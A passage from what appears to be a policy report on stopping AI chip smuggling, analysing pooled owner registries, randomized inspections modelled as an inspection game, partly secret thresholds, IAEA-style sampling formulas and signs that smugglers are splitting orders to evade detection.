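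The registry should keep entries for companies that have closed, because shell companies often disappear after a sale. The BIS rule on linked data centers is no substitute, because it does not pool sites by owner.

### Random checks and the inspection game

Even good pooling will miss lots whose links are well hidden. Random checks do not depend on finding a link, and game theory explains why they can deter diversion.

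Suppose a smuggler gains *g* from an undetected diversion and loses *s* if caught, and an agency checks the fleet with probability *x*. If a check always finds a diversion, smuggling pays when (1 − *x*)*g* is greater than *xs*. The agency can therefore deter it by making

*x* > *g* / (*g* + *s*).

A fixed, public rule that exempts small fleets sets *x* at zero for them, so any gain makes diversion worthwhile. Inspecting everyone would deter smugglers but waste effort on lawful operators, and an agency that found no violations would be tempted to stop. *Inspection Games* (2002), a survey of the mathematical literature by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, analyzes this conflict. In the basic game, neither side has a fixed choice that remains best once the other adapts. In the stable outcome, both sides randomize and some violations still occur.

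They also show that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate. If the rate is just high enough, the operator's best response is to obey the law. The agency therefore has good reason to publish how often it checks small fleets, as long as nobody can predict which ones it will check.

Suppose a smuggler makes $20,000 per chip, or $1.28 million on 64 chips, and would lose $10 million if caught. The agency would have to check about 11% of such fleets to deter a single diversion. A 5% rate would not be enough. But a smuggler with 32 lots faces 32 draws, and the chance that the agency picks at least one is

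1 − 0.95³² = 81%.

If finding one lot exposes the rest and wipes out the whole gain, the scheme loses money on average. This remedy works especially well against splitting, because a single fleet of 2,048 chips would face only a 5% chance of a random check. It also works much better with pooling, because without pooling the agency may catch one lot and never look for the other 31.

Random checks deter poorly when *s*, the smuggler's loss if caught, is small. A shell company has few assets to lose, and its owners may be beyond the reach of American courts. If *s* is only $1 million, the agency would have to check 56% of 64-chip fleets to deter a single diversion. Random checks are therefore likely to deter established operators more than shell companies. For shell companies, checks on new customers before shipment matter more.

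Return requests are probably the cheapest way to make random checks on chips already abroad. At the illustrative costs in the previous section, checking 5% of 1,000 small fleets every quarter would cost the agency $600,000 a year and lawful operators up to $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. That would save money, but the agency should still make occasional random checks elsewhere so that smugglers cannot avoid checks by changing countries.

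Random checks can also raise false suspicions. If 1% of fleets have diverted chips, 200 checks would find about two of them. If 3% of lawful operators fail because of lost records or late couriers, about six more fleets would come under suspicion. The agency should treat a failed check as a new alert and estimate the probability of diversion as it would for any other alert.

In return, the agency would learn how common diversion is among fleets that raised no suspicion, because it picks the fleets at random. This rate cannot be learned from prosecutions. If 200 accurate checks found no diversions, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.5%.

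### Keeping thresholds partly secret

An agency could publish its random-check rate, its penalties and the kinds of evidence it considers, but withhold the exact thresholds and pooling windows. Smugglers would then find it harder to choose a lot size that avoids attention. They could still learn from experience which lots attracted a response, so the agency should vary the thresholds slightly and raise the chance of an inspection gradually. For example, the chance could rise as the diversion probability goes from 8% to 16%, instead of jumping from almost zero to certainty at 12.5%.

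Secrecy harms lawful operators. They cannot tell how to avoid an inspection, and they may suspect favoritism if the agency treats two similar companies differently. If the agency mistakenly pools a company with an unrelated one, the company cannot dispute a link it does not know about. An independent reviewer with access to the thresholds could check for such mistakes, and the agency should disclose the supposed link before it imposes a long hold.

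Secrets may also leak from the companies that handle the alerts. The Super Micro indictment charges a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Taiwanese prosecutors describe an Nvidia manager as the "central figure" in their case. If these allegations are true, some smugglers had help from industry insiders. Exporters therefore should not receive the agency's full schedule, and few of their employees should know their company's alert settings.

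### What nuclear safeguards offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar problem with small removals. It uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA considers gradual removals as well as sudden ones, so a state cannot escape scrutiny by taking a little at a time.

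An agency that tracks chips could keep the same kind of running total. For instance, it might aim to detect the loss of 758 H100-equivalents by any one owner within a year, in however many lots. This detection goal reuses the 12,000,000 TPP line.

The IAEA's sampling formula then gives the number of items to check. Suppose *M* chips are missing from a fleet of *N*, and the agency checks *n* at random. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*M*. Setting this equal to β, the accepted risk of a miss (not the exponent in the harm formula), gives

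*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*M*)).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 200 missing chips among 2,000, the agency has to check

2,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) ≈ 30 chips.

| Fleet size | Missing chips | Chips to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 64 | 92 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 625 |
| 64 | 6 | 26 |

Finding a 10% loss takes about 30 checks whether the fleet has 2,000 chips or 50,000, and even a 64-chip fleet needs 26. Pooling small lots therefore saves many checks. The agency would need 832 checks to detect six missing chips in each of 32 lots of 64 chips separately, but only 32 to detect the same 192 missing chips in the combined fleet. It would then know that chips were missing from the pool, but would have to investigate further to find out which lots had lost them.

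One way the comparison with nuclear material fails is that a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, while even eight chips can be harmful. A chip agency's significant quantity would therefore be a policy choice, and the agency would need to update it as chips improve.

The legal position also differs, because states accept IAEA inspections under formal agreements and declare their material, while a chip operator is usually a private company that may owe the United States no inventory. The formula depends on an accurate list of what should be there and assumes that inspectors always recognize a missing chip. If they spot a replica only half the time, they need about 60 checks instead of 30, and if they never spot one, no sample is large enough.

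Inspecting a sample of declared items also cannot reveal an undeclared site. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The IAEA later began to use a broader range of information about each state. For chips, the equivalent is to compare inspection results with sales, customs and financing records, particularly because many smuggled chips never reach the data center named in the paperwork.

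### Signs that a schedule is failing

The clearest warning is a cluster of lots just below a threshold. If scrutiny increases at 100 chips, and orders for 88 or 96 outnumber those for 104 or 112 by three to one, some buyers may be choosing sizes to avoid it. The cluster may also have an innocent cause, because servers usually hold eight chips and racks come in standard sizes. The agency should therefore compare the pattern with orders from before the schedule took effect. A cluster that appears only afterward is much more suspicious, and one that moves with the threshold is hard to explain innocently.

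Another sign is a growing number of small new customers at one reseller while its total sales stay about the same. This could mean a large buyer has split its orders. The agency should watch how long those customers stay in business and whether their chips ever come online.

Random checks are a more direct test. If the agency finds diversion more often among fleets just below a threshold than among similar fleets just above it, smugglers have probably learned where the threshold is. The agency will need enough checks to tell this pattern apart from chance, since two cases in one group and one in the other would be very weak evidence.

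Even when nobody can recover chips found in China, the agency should trace their serial numbers, as Gigabyte did with the Shanghai rack, and check whether they raised any alerts. If they raised none, the tracking system missed the diversion, and changing the threshold will not help. If analysts saw alerts and dismissed them as too small, the agency should recalculate the threshold with the related lots included.
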